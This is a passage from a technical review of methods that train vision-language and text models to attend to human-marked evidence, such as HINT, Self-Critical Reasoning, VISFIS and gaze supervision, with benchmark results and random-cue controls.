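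The new split makes guessing much less successful. Always giving the most common training answer for each type of question scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The second score would be zero if annotators always agreed on the answer. A model given only the question falls from 43.01% to 15.95%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge falls from 59.71% to 36.33%. Both datasets take their images from the same collection, so unfamiliar kinds of image don't explain the drop.

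Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model that needs no human maps. One part recognizes what is in the image, and another predicts the type of answer needed, such as a colour. The model reached 31.30% on VQA-CP, compared with 24.96% for the older model they built on, but it was less accurate on VQA v2. HINT was a way to improve an existing model without redesigning it.

### What HINT achieved

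The most useful comparison is between HINT and what Selvaraju and colleagues call attention alignment. Both start from the same UpDn model and use the same human maps and ranking loss, but attention alignment applies the loss to attention weights, while HINT applies it to gradients. The reported numbers changed between the paper's first and final versions, and later papers cite both sets, so the table includes both.

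| Model | VQA-CP, first version | VQA-CP, final version |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.49% | 39.49% |
| UpDn with attention alignment | 38.5% | 39.37% |
| UpDn with HINT | 47.7% | 46.73% |

HINT gains more than 7 points in both versions, while attention alignment gains nothing. HINT's gain is large for the amount of annotation, since the 40,554 maps cover only about 6% of the questions in VQA. Accuracy rose steadily as Selvaraju and colleagues added more maps.

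However, the gain varied widely by question type. In the first version, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 45.21% to 70.04%, and on the broad "other" category from 42.98% to 46.31%. On questions with numerical answers, which mostly require counting objects, accuracy fell from 11.96% to 10.68%. If the model had generally become better at finding the relevant objects, counting should have improved too.

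In the first version, accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 data drops from 62.85% to 62.35% with HINT and to 60.95% with attention alignment. The published figure for HINT is about 63.4%, a small improvement over UpDn. But Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) note in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* that this result came from fine-tuning on the whole training set, including questions without human maps.

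HINT didn't improve image captioning. Selvaraju and colleagues measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people. With HINT, the score fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard version of the data and stayed at 0.90 on a version in which the combinations of objects differ between training and testing.

The model's importances came to resemble the human maps more closely on new images. In the final version of the paper, the rank correlation for visual question answering rose from −0.09 to 0.18. The first version reports a smaller rise, from 0.007 to 0.06. It also reports a rise from 0.008 to 0.17 for captioning, which used object outlines instead of human maps. All of these correlations are low. HINT directly trains how the model ranks regions, so the result mainly shows that some of what the model learned carries over to new images.

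### The case for gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that HINT beat attention alignment because gradients are more faithful than attention weights. To check this, they ran an occlusion test, hiding one region at a time and measuring how much the predicted answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention weights and 0.48 with gradients.

This is good evidence that attention weights were a poor guide to what UpDn relied on, but a correlation of 0.48 still leaves a lot of disagreement. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a region, whereas hiding the region is a large change, and a network can respond quite differently to the two. Testing an ordinary model also doesn't guarantee that its gradients will stay as faithful once training rewards them for resembling human annotations. A later section discusses this problem.

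It is also unclear whether better faithfulness explains the gain in accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues got the same improvement on VQA-CP when they replaced the human maps with random scores, as the next section describes. Supervising gradients changed the model more than supervising attention weights did, but that doesn't show that the human maps caused the improvement.

### Self-Critical Reasoning

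A model can give the right region high importance for the correct answer and still choose a wrong one. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives an example from VQA-CP, where bathrooms are rare in the training data and bedrooms are common. A model may use the sink as evidence for "bathroom" but be even more sensitive to it when scoring "bedroom". HINT uses only the importance scores for the correct answer, so it wouldn't detect this error. Self-Critical Reasoning adds a penalty for it.

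The method begins with a list of six regions that are likely to matter. The list can come from VQA-HAT maps, from people's written explanations of an answer, or from the nouns in the question and answer, which require no extra annotation. Wu and Mooney then define the sensitivity S(a, r) of an answer a to a region r with the same sum of gradients as HINT.

The first part of the loss requires at least one listed region to matter as much as every region outside the list:

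influence loss = min over listed r of Σ max(S(correct, r′) − S(correct, r), 0), summed over unlisted r′

This is a weaker requirement than HINT's full ranking. In the example with three regions, suppose A and B are on the list. HINT's loss is 0.5, but the influence loss is zero because B already has a higher score than C. Wu and Mooney argue that matching the exact human order is unnecessary, and written explanations don't provide such an order.

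The second part takes the listed region that best meets this requirement, r\*, and considers up to five wrong answers that the model currently ranks above the correct one:

self-critical loss = Σ d(a) × (S(a, r\*) − S(correct, r\*)), summed over those wrong answers a

The factor d(a) measures how much the wrong answer differs in meaning from the correct one, so "cattle" incurs little penalty when the answer is "cow". If the sensitivity to the sink is 0.5 for the wrong answer "bedroom" and 0.3 for the correct answer "bathroom", and d is 0.6, the loss is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Training can reduce the loss by making "bedroom" less sensitive to the sink or "bathroom" more so.

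HINT's ranking loss is at its minimum when all gradients are zero, but the self-critical loss can go lower. It becomes negative when the correct answer is more sensitive to the region than competing answers are, so it rewards the model for using the image. This reward applies only while some wrong answer ranks above the correct one, so the loss has no effect on training questions that the model can already answer from the wording alone.

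The method improved on HINT's results on VQA-CP, with each figure for Self-Critical Reasoning an average of three runs.

| Model | Source of the important regions | Accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, as Wu and Mooney report it | None | 39.7% |
| HINT, first version | VQA-HAT maps | 47.7% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | Nouns in the question and answer | 48.47% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | VQA-HAT maps | 49.17% |
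| Self-Critical Reasoning | Written explanations | 49.45% |

Most of the gain came from the influence loss. With written explanations, it reached 47.8% accuracy on its own, and adding the self-critical loss raised this to 49.5%. As with HINT, accuracy improved greatly on yes/no questions and fell slightly on number questions. On VQA v2, accuracy was a little over a point lower than UpDn's.

Wu and Mooney also counted how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key region than the correct answer was. This happened for 35.5% of all test questions with UpDn and for 20.4% after training with VQA-HAT maps. Part of this drop comes from the model making fewer mistakes overall. But the error rate fell by only about a sixth, while this count fell by more than two fifths, so the loss seems to have had its intended effect on the gradients.

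The result for the version without human annotations is harder to reconcile with the original motivation. Its lists contained only slightly more than half of the regions that human maps or explanations would have selected, yet its accuracy was within a point of the versions that used those human annotations.

### Attention supervision after 2019

For a few years the evidence seemed to favour gradients. In early tests for VISFIS, Ying and colleagues also found that supervising UpDn's attention weights didn't work. They compared several attribution methods as training targets, and plain gradients did best, ahead of a more complex gradient method and methods that hide regions. They replaced HINT's ranking loss with cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of scores but not their size. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor therefore no longer reduces the loss, although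 tiny gradients in the right proportions still minimise it.

The same experiments cast doubt on the size of HINT's advantage. On three other datasets with changed answer statistics, HINT's out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below that of plain UpDn to 1.2 points above it, and Self-Critical Reasoning did no better. The assessment of attention alignment has also changed, because *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that it can help considerably when the model's input contains the relevant objects.

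Recent work on large vision-language models has returned to supervising attention weights. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) fine-tuned two such models with a Kullback–Leibler loss on the attention from the answer to the image in every layer. One task was to count how often two lines cross. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scored 27.91% without fine-tuning, 49.11% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 55% with the attention loss.

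This result is consistent with the banana example. The question about the lines is the same for every picture, and each count from 0 to 5 is equally common, so the question gives no information about the answer. Lowering the task loss therefore already requires using the image, and attention supervision only has to direct the model's attention to the right part of it.

*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites HINT as a precedent but also supervises attention. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training reinforces the ones that a checker marks as correct. For correct answers only, an added loss pulls the model's attention towards boxes around the relevant evidence. These boxes come largely from automatic annotation. Adding the loss to this training raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points across three Qwen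 models.

Both of these newer losses still have a version of the old loophole. They rescale the attention within the image to sum to one and compare only its distribution with the target, so a model that gives the whole image 2% of its attention can satisfy the loss if most of that 2% falls on the right region. Hu and colleagues chose this rescaling to avoid dictating how much the model should rely on the image compared with the text.

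## Do the gains in visual question answering come from the human annotations?

HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 to 10 points. The gain could come from the human maps and explanations, or simply from adding another loss. The extra loss competes with the task loss, so the model fits the training answers less closely, and that alone could help on a test where the training answers are misleading. A random-cue control, which replaces the human scores with random ones, can separate the two explanations. If random scores work as well as human ones, the human data didn't produce the gain.

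### Replacing the human cues with random ones

Shrestha and colleagues ran this control in 2020. They trained UpDn on VQA-CP and then fine-tuned copies of it with HINT or Self-Critical Reasoning, using four kinds of cue:

- Human cues came from VQA-HAT maps for HINT, which cover about 9% of the training questions, and from written explanations for Self-Critical Reasoning.
- Inverted cues replaced each region's human score s with 1 − s, which rewarded the model for relying on regions that people had ignored.
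- Fixed random cues gave each region a score drawn at random between 0 and 1.
- Changing random cues were random scores drawn afresh for every pass through the data.

UpDn alone reached 84.0% on the training questions and 40.1% on the test questions. The table gives the results after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | Self-Critical Reasoning, training | Self-Critical Reasoning, test |
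|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Changing random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Training a model to rely on the wrong regions worked as well as training it to rely on the right ones. The result for random cues that keep changing is the most striking, because these cues contain no pattern to learn. Whatever importances the model assigns, about half of all pairs of regions will be in the wrong order. The model can therefore achieve a lasting reduction in HINT's ranking loss only by making the importances more alike, which gives it no information about where to look.

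To check whether chance could explain the small differences between cues, Shrestha and colleagues drew 5,000 subsets of the test questions, calculated each variant's accuracy on every subset and used Welch's t-test to compare the averages. This test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. That probability was 0.3 or higher between variants with different cues, and practically zero between any variant and plain UpDn. A high probability doesn't prove that two variants are equal, but these differed by at most 0.2 points, so any effect of the human cues on overall accuracy was tiny compared with the gain of 8 or 9 points.

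### Why a worse fit can raise the score on VQA-CP

In every variant, accuracy fell by at least 8 points on the training questions and rose on the test questions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the design of VQA-CP, where the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set. A model that has learned to prefer "no" therefore does worse on the test set than one with no preference.

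Suppose "no" is the correct answer to 70% of the yes/no questions in the training set and 30% in the test set. A model that ignores the image and always answers "no" scores 70% on the training set and 30% on the test set. If some disturbance makes it choose between "yes" and "no" at random, its training accuracy falls to 50% and its test accuracy rises to 50%, although it still ignores the image.

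This explanation predicts that the gain should be concentrated in yes/no questions, and it was.

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, changing random cues | 67.1% | 13.9% | 46.9% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, human cues | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning, changing random cues | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

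It also predicts that the same training should lower accuracy when the answer statistics don't change between training and test. On VQA v2, where training and test questions have similar statistics, UpDn scored 64.4%. Fine-tuning on the questions with cues lowered its score to between 59.1% and 61.5%, depending on the method and the cues.

### A penalty that needs no cues

If a worse fit is enough, there should be no need for maps or attributions at all. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

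total loss = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ × BCE(p, 0)

UpDn gives each candidate answer its own score p between 0 and 1, and binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard measure of how far these scores are from their targets. For the correct answer, the first term is −log p and the second is −λ log(1 − p). If λ is 1, their sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so the penalty keeps the model from becoming confident even when it is right. The penalty's pull towards zero is proportional to the current score, so it is strongest for answers the model already favours, which tend to be the common ones in training.

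With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, UpDn scored 48.9% on the VQA-CP test, about the same as with HINT or Self-Critical Reasoning. Applying it to all training questions gave 48.2%. The 1% version also reduced accuracy less on other data, scoring 78.0% on the training questions and 62.6% on VQA v2. The penalty raises the VQA-CP score about as much as human maps do and costs less than collecting them.

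### What the human cues did change

These experiments show that the gain on VQA-CP didn't require human cues, but the cues did affect the models somewhat. The rank correlation between HINT's importances and the human maps was 0.10 after training with human maps, about 0.05 after training with random cues, and 0.01 for UpDn. The human maps also changed which questions HINT answered correctly. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often two variants were both right or both wrong. HINT with human cues agreed with the other three variants on 90% to 92% of questions, while those three agreed with one another on 94% to 97%. They took the high overlap as a sign that all the variants work in much the same way. That seems fair, but the human maps evidently made more difference than replacing one set of meaningless cues with another.

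Some results suggest that this difference was useful. Self-Critical Reasoning scored 2.9 points higher on "other" questions with human cues than with random cues that kept changing, but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the total. On VQA v2, HINT scored 61.3% with human maps and about 59.5% with random cues, though Self-Critical Reasoning showed no such advantage. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy on VQA-CP, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

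Even with human cues, most correct answers were poorly grounded. For each correct answer, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant regions in the human data. This was true of 29.76% of correct answers for HINT and 19.78% for Self-Critical Reasoning. Both methods did better with human cues than with any others, and a random choice among the usual 36 regions would succeed only about 8% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, because a model that had learned to use the image should be able to improve on the test without getting much worse at its training questions.

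### VISFIS and its four objectives

Ying and colleagues took up this challenge in 2022 with a method that uses the annotations in four ways, because they suspected that earlier methods extracted little from them. They also included a random-cue control.

Let x be the input, y the correct answer and f(x) the model's probabilities for all answers. The human scores e mark some regions as relevant, and u denotes the remaining, irrelevant regions. The input x_e keeps only the relevant regions and x_u only the irrelevant ones, with every number in a hidden region's vector replaced by −1. The model's attributions are ẽ, and its attributions for the irrelevant regions are ẽ_u.

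| Objective | Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy(f(x_e), y) | The right answer when only the relevant regions are visible |
| Uncertainty | KL(uniform, f(x_u)) | Equal probabilities for all answers when only irrelevant regions are visible |
| Invariance | sum of the absolute values of ẽ_u | Attributions near zero for irrelevant regions |
| Alignment | −cosine similarity(e, ẽ) | Attributions in the same proportions as the human scores |

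VISFIS adds all four to the task loss, each with its own weight. The first two change the model's input and check its answer, so making a heat map look right is not enough to satisfy them. The uncertainty objective directly penalizes guessing from the question. Suppose the bananas are hidden and there are four possible colours. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the uncertainty loss is 2.08. The loss falls to 0.05 if the model gives "yellow" 40% and the others 20% each, and to zero if all four are equally likely.

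Ying and colleagues tested UpDn on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, GQA has photos with automatically generated questions, and VQA-HAT has photos with questions written by people. They grouped each dataset's questions by their first few words, then put 80% of some groups on the training side and 20% in the out-of-distribution test, and reversed those proportions for the other groups. Their main VQA-HAT results include only "other" questions, which leaves out the yes/no questions that produced most of the gain on VQA-CP.

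They also trained the model to answer correctly while a new random set of regions was hidden each time, as a comparison that uses no annotations. The table calls this "random hiding" and lists in-distribution accuracy first, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 71.37% / 36.80% | 51.82% / 31.80% | 37.53% / 28.76% |
| Random hiding | 71.72% / 39.08% | 51.59% / 31.65% | 37.99% / 29.34% |
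| VISFIS | 72.82% / 43.78% | 54.81% / 34.88% | 38.75% / 31.21% |
| VISFIS with random cues | 69.70% / 33.28% | 49.82% / 29.93% | 37.16% / 27.51% |

These results are very different from those on VQA-CP. On these datasets, random cues lowered accuracy, and VISFIS also improved in-distribution accuracy. Forgetting which answers are common would not improve in-distribution accuracy, because those answers are just as common in the in-distribution test. So the content of the annotations did matter here.

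### How much of the VISFIS gain depends on the annotations

On CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS scores 10.5 points higher than its random-cue control, but this gap overstates the value of the annotations because the control does worse than no supervision. To find out why, Ying and colleagues gave random cues to one objective at a time and correct cues to the other three.

| Objective with random cues | Out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI |
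|---|---|
| None | 43.78% |
| Invariance | 44.20% |
| Uncertainty | 41.87% |
| Alignment | 39.58% |
| Sufficiency | 36.70% |

Most of the harm came from the sufficiency objective. With random cues, this objective hides the same arbitrary regions for a given question throughout training, so the model may have to guess or memorize the colour of a sphere it cannot see. The same kind of training improves accuracy when the hidden regions change each time, as in random hiding.

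Random hiding is therefore a fairer comparison. It accounts for 2.3 of the 7.0 points gained on CLEVR-XAI, and the remaining 4.7 points are a better estimate of what the annotations added. This estimate is still inexact because VISFIS also has three objectives that random hiding lacks. The annotations do seem to have helped through the alignment objective, since accuracy fell by 4.2 points when only that objective's cues were random. They apparently didn't help through the invariance objective, because accuracy was slightly higher when its cues were random.

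The size of the gain also depends on the data split. Ying and colleagues split CLEVR-XAI in three other ways, and VISFIS improved out-of-distribution accuracy over UpDn by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. UpDn scored between 50% and 59% on these splits, so the split in the main results was unusually hard.

A stronger model, LXMERT, gained less from the annotations. This Transformer, pretrained on a large collection of images and text, reached 73.76% out of distribution on CLEVR-XAI without any annotations, about twice UpDn's accuracy. VISFIS raised this by only about one point, to 74.83%, and with random cues it fell to 71.81%. Ying and colleagues didn't test LXMERT on the other two datasets because its pretraining data had included them.

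### When the relevant object is missing from the input

Reich and Schultz offered another reason why earlier gains were so small. UpDn and LXMERT process the regions that an object detector found, not the image itself. If the detector mistakes a cow for a dog, the model can't identify the cow by attending to that region. An alignment loss that still directs attention there trains the model to base the answer "cow" on the features of a dog.

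This problem was common. In GQA, the model's input correctly represented all the required objects for only 30% of the training questions. The cues were also inaccurate. Researchers usually convert annotations into region scores by location alone, counting a region as relevant if it overlaps enough with a relevant object. The average question had 5.4 relevant regions by this standard. When Reich and Schultz also required the detected object's name and attributes to match the annotated ones, the number fell to 2.6. More than half of the regions marked as relevant by location alone therefore showed something else.

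They needed image features they could read in order to check and correct the input, so they represented each detected object by its position and by word vectors for its name and attributes. For each training question, they corrected the names of relevant objects that the detector had misnamed and added relevant objects it had missed. They left the test inputs unchanged, but also reported separate results for the roughly one quarter of test questions whose input was already complete.

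The table shows UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy on GQA. "Standard" training uses the detector's output and cues based on location, while "corrected" training uses the repaired input and cues based on both location and content.

| Added training method | All questions, standard | All questions, corrected | Complete input, standard | Complete input, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.18% | 45.40% | 55.92% | 62.54% |
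| Attention alignment | 42.30% | 46.84% | 55.25% | 66.17% |
| HINT | 41.77% | 46.47% | 54.83% | 64.17% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | 42.89% | 46.63% | 56.13% | 64.34% |
| VISFIS | 44.06% | 48.67% | 57.60% | 68.84% |

Only VISFIS made a clear improvement with standard training, but every method helped with corrected training. On questions with complete input, VISFIS added 6.3 points, attention alignment 3.6, Self-Critical Reasoning 1.8 and HINT 1.6. Selvaraju and colleagues had found the simple attention alignment method useless, but here it did better than HINT. The earlier conclusion that attention weights aren't worth supervising may therefore have been due more to faulty inputs and cues than to the weights themselves.

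Repairing the input without any alignment loss added 6.6 points on the same questions, slightly more than VISFIS added afterwards. The benefit didn't extend to the full in-distribution test, where VISFIS with corrected training scored 61.33% and plain UpDn with standard training scored 62.12%.

Reich and Schultz didn't run a random-cue control, so part of the improvement could still be ordinary regularization. They did compare better and worse cues on the same corrected input, which addresses a similar question. On questions with complete input, replacing cues based on location alone with cues that also matched the content raised accuracy from 63.99% to 66.17% for attention alignment and from 66.40% to 68.84% for VISFIS. The training was otherwise the same, so these gains seem to come from more accurate annotations. Better cues changed accuracy by less than one point for HINT and Self-Critical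 Reasoning.

The results for LXMERT were mixed. On questions with complete input, corrected training with VISFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 69.90% to 72.73%, but HINT lowered it to 67.66% and Self-Critical Reasoning left it almost unchanged. With standard training, VISFIS lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 3.3 points. This LXMERT was a smaller version that Reich and Schultz had pretrained only on GQA, so it isn't directly comparable with the one Ying and colleagues used.

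### A test that defeats guessing

All these comparisons treat out-of-distribution accuracy as a sign that a model uses the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found this sign unreliable. On a shifted GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but about two thirds of those correct answers weren't based on the relevant objects. Changing how often each answer occurs makes one kind of guessing less successful but doesn't prevent other kinds.

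They built a stricter test by changing the image features and keeping the question the same. If the correct answer to a question about an animal is "cat", they edit the cat's features to describe a dog, then a bird, and so on for up to ten alternatives. The correct answer changes each time, so a model has to use the edited object to get every answer right.

| UpDn's training | Original questions | Edited questions |
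|---|---|---|
| Standard input | 40.09% | 16.27% |
| Corrected input | 41.67% | 64.36% |

The two models score almost the same on the original questions but 48 points apart on the edited ones. Another system, which uses fixed rules to look up the answer in the detected objects, reached 81.23%. The corrected training used annotations of the relevant objects to repair the input, without an alignment loss. At least in this setting, a model can learn to rely on the right objects if its training input consistently contains them, even without a loss term for where it should look.

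### Computed relevance and recorded attention

The strongest evidence that annotations help comes from datasets in which no one recorded human attention. In CLEVR-XAI, a program generates both the scene and the question, so the exact pixels of the relevant objects are known. GQA uses photos in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and their relations. A program then generates each question from these labels, and the objects the question refers to count as relevant. The people who labelled the photos did not look for answers or mark which objects mattered to a question.

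VQA-HAT is the only one of the three that records what people chose to look at, and the evidence from it conflicts. Ying and colleagues found an out-of-distribution gain of about 2.5 points over UpDn and 1.9 over random hiding, and the gain disappeared with random cues. When Reich and Schultz tested this with their own image features, UpDn scored 24.4% without VISFIS and 24.1% with it. Corrected training didn't produce a consistent benefit either. On questions with complete input, scores were 28.6% without an added method, 28.6% with VISFIS, 28.9% with HINT and 26.6% with attention alignment. Individual runs differed from these averages by up to two or three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

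The VQA-HAT experiment was also a weaker version of the GQA experiment. The annotations available for VQA-HAT's photos name only 80 kinds of object and give no attributes, compared with 1,702 object names in GQA. A heat map doesn't identify the object a person was looking at, so Reich and Schultz had to infer it. Many of the questions also need common sense, and it isn't obvious which objects are relevant to them. Reich and Schultz draw no firm conclusion about the cause and recommend GQA for this kind of analysis.

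These results are discouraging for gaze but not conclusive, because none of the experiments used eye tracking. They show that precise information about the relevant objects can help a model that has those objects in its input. Gaze is less precise, since people also look at other things while searching, and an eye tracker records a position rather than an object. Gaze is unnecessary when a program can compute the relevant objects. It would be most useful for ordinary photos and open-ended questions, where the evidence for human maps is weakest.

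Experiments with gaze also need stricter controls than random scores, because a map can apparently resemble human gaze without containing much information about the task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaze of 49 people describing images with the attention of four captioning models trained without gaze data. Two viewers' gaze maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27. The attention maps of the two models with an older type of text generator matched individual viewers 81% to 89% as well as viewers matched each other, even though these maps were diffuse and changed less between tasks than human gaze did.

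Random scores lack the general features of human gaze, such as its smoothness and its concentration near the centre of the image. A gaze loss could therefore beat a random-cue control just by teaching the model those features. Replacing each gaze map with one recorded for a different image, or with the average of all maps, would test whether the gaze for that particular image and question matters.

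### Tests on vision-language models

In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) used real gaze to supervise newer question-answering models. They recorded the gaze of 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts, producing 4,638 gaze maps. They then fine-tuned four small open vision-language models with and without a loss that pulls the attention between the text and the image towards the gaze map, and averaged each result over three runs.

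| Model | Without gaze loss | With gaze loss |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.58% | 63.77% |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.91% | 65.45% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.36% | 67.92% |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.49% | 72.67% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the fourth is not. Salamatian and colleagues suggest that ChartGemma had little left to gain because its earlier training included more than 120,000 charts.

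The comparison didn't include a model trained on random or mismatched gaze, so the gains could come from the content of the gaze or just from adding a loss. The gains were larger with less data, reaching 3.9 points for InternVL2-8B with a quarter of the dataset. That fits the idea that gaze supplies missing information, but ordinary regularization also tends to help more when data is scarce.

A test with blurred images is more informative. When Salamatian and colleagues blurred the regions people had looked at, accuracy fell to 60.84% for InternVL2-8B trained with gaze and 61.02% for the version trained without it, so the gaze-trained model lost its advantage. When they blurred everything else, it kept a lead of 2.7 points. Its advantage therefore does seem to depend on the regions people looked at. The model may still have learned something simple from the gaze maps, such as attending to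 the plotted data rather than the margins, and it might have learned that equally well from average gaze maps.

The result also depended on the details of the method. For TinyLLaVA, three other ways of measuring the disagreement with gaze all gave lower accuracy than training without gaze. Applying the loss to all layers (57.27%) or to the last ten (60.20%), instead of the first ten (63.77%), also gave lower accuracy than training without gaze. Smoothing the gaze maps twice as much raised the correlation between the model's attention and the gaze maps from 0.39 to 0.49, but lowered accuracy to 61.49%. The dataset has only a training set and a validation set of 922 maps, so the same questions were apparently used both to choose the settings and to measure the gains. TinyLLaVA's gain is about 11 more correct answers out of 922, and InternVL2-8B's is about 24.

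Fine-tuning on these yes/no questions also made the models worse at other tasks, though the gaze loss reduced the decline. On ChartQA, a standard test of chart understanding, InternVL2-8B scored 83.28% before fine-tuning, 50.28% after fine-tuning without the gaze loss and 53.08% with it. Training on full-sentence answers led to a smaller decline, with scores of 77.25% without the gaze loss and 79.85% with it.

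*Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) offers a more closely matched comparison, though without human gaze. It trained three versions of Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, on the same images, questions, answers and reasoning. The reasoning contained no locations in one version, marked objects with boxes in another, and marked them with points in the third. Including locations raised all four reported scores by 6 to 24 points. A further reward for accurate locations changed the scores by only −1.7 to +1.6 points, so most of the benefit came from including locations in the reasoning. The experiments did not include a version trained on random or deliberately wrong locations, which would have shown how much the correctness of the locations mattered.

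## Does readers' gaze improve text classifiers and language models?

Experiments on text can use a stricter control than the random scores used in visual question answering. Rare words take longer to read, so word frequencies can stand in for gaze. If a model learns as much from word frequencies, there is little reason to record gaze. Barrett and colleagues made this comparison in 2018, in an early attempt to train a text classifier's attention with readers' gaze.

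### Learning attention from newspaper readers

Their classifier is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each word i. A small learned function turns each vector into an attention score aᵢ. Instead of applying softmax, the model divides the scores by their sum, and it classifies the sentence from the weighted average of the word vectors:

s = Σᵢ (aᵢ / Σₖ aₖ) × hᵢ

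Training alternates between sentences with labels and sentences with gaze data:

1. A weighted coin flip decides which kind of sentence the next batch contains.
2. If the sentences have labels, the model predicts a category for each, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction.
3. If they have gaze data, training ignores the predicted category. It reduces the squared difference between each word's attention and its human score, multiplied by λ. The human score is the word's rescaled mean fixation duration.

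No sentence needs both a label and a gaze recording, because the two kinds of batch adjust the same network. Training on newspaper sentences with gaze recordings also changes how the network scores words in a tweet. Barrett and colleagues therefore did not need to record gaze themselves, and used existing recordings for 2,368 sentences from the Dundee corpus and 700 from ZuCo. The method relies on a strong assumption, that the words people linger on in a newspaper are also the ones that matter for detecting abuse or a grammatical error.

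They tested the method on three tasks: recognizing positive or negative sentiment, finding sentences with grammatical errors in essays by learners of English, and detecting racist or sexist tweets in two datasets. For sentiment, they trained the model on tweets and tested it on both tweets and text messages. The table gives F1 scores averaged over 10 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are correctly flagged) with recall (the share of relevant sentences that the model finds).

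| Test | Training sentences | No added target | Word frequency | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tweets | 7,177 | 35.70 | 37.78 | 40.23 |
| Positive tweets | 7,177 | 63.63 | 64.78 | 64.96 |
| Negative text messages | 7,177 | 43.77 | 45.24 | 45.77 |
| Positive text messages | 7,177 | 57.08 | 57.45 | 58.50 |
| Grammatical errors | 28,731 | 83.84 | 83.89 | 84.28 |
| Abusive tweets, smaller dataset | 5,529 | 68.29 | 68.54 | 69.30 |
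| Abusive tweets, larger dataset | 11,225 | 74.16 | 75.48 | 75.61 |
| Mean | | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 |

Gaze gave the best score on every test. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it also makes models more robust across domains. Only the text messages test this, since the model trained on tweets. Gaze improved scores on the text messages too, but by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 on tweets.

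### How much of the gain comes from word frequency?

In the word-frequency control, Barrett and colleagues kept the gaze sentences and the training procedure but replaced each word's fixation duration with its negative log frequency in the British National Corpus, so rare words scored highest.

Gaze raised the mean F1 score by 1.75 points. Word frequency, which uses no information about readers, raised it by 0.96 points, about 55% as much. Close to half of the 0.79-point difference came from the test on negative tweets. On the other six tests, gaze's advantage averaged about half a point.

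The comparison with frequency is also fairer than the comparison with no added target. Barrett and colleagues chose the training settings for each model by its score on validation data. The gaze and frequency models had two extra settings, λ and the bias of the coin, which allowed up to 75 combinations, while a model without an added target had only three options for the learning rate. This wider choice may explain some of the 1.75-point difference between the gaze model and the model with no added target, but it doesn't explain the 0.79-point difference between the gaze and frequency models.

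Barrett and colleagues report that gaze was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.01). However, they ran this test with only one random seed, which sets the model's starting values. The test resamples the data to see whether the result depends on which sentences were in the test set. It can't show whether different starting values would have changed the result, and a lead of half a point could easily depend on them. The published averages over 10 seeds are more reassuring, but Barrett and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

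The study did not include a control with random or shuffled durations. Part of the 0.96-point gain from word frequency could therefore come from ordinary regularization, as with the random cues in visual question answering.

Barrett and colleagues also found that, without an added target, the models' attention fell on one or two continuous stretches of a sentence and often on common function words. With gaze as the target, attention was more spread out and differed between tasks. In one sexist tweet, the abuse detector gave weight to the "BUT" that followed "I'm not sexist", and the grammar model to "standards" in the phrase "a double standards". They say they cherry-picked this example but that it matches what they saw elsewhere. They did not publish the same comparison for the frequency model, which would probably also move attention away from common words.

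### Predicted gaze as a multiplier

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, also acted on attention weights, but without an alignment loss. They trained a separate network to predict how long people would look at each word, then multiplied the model's attention scores by the predictions:

attention weight of word i = softmax(uᵢ × scoreᵢ)

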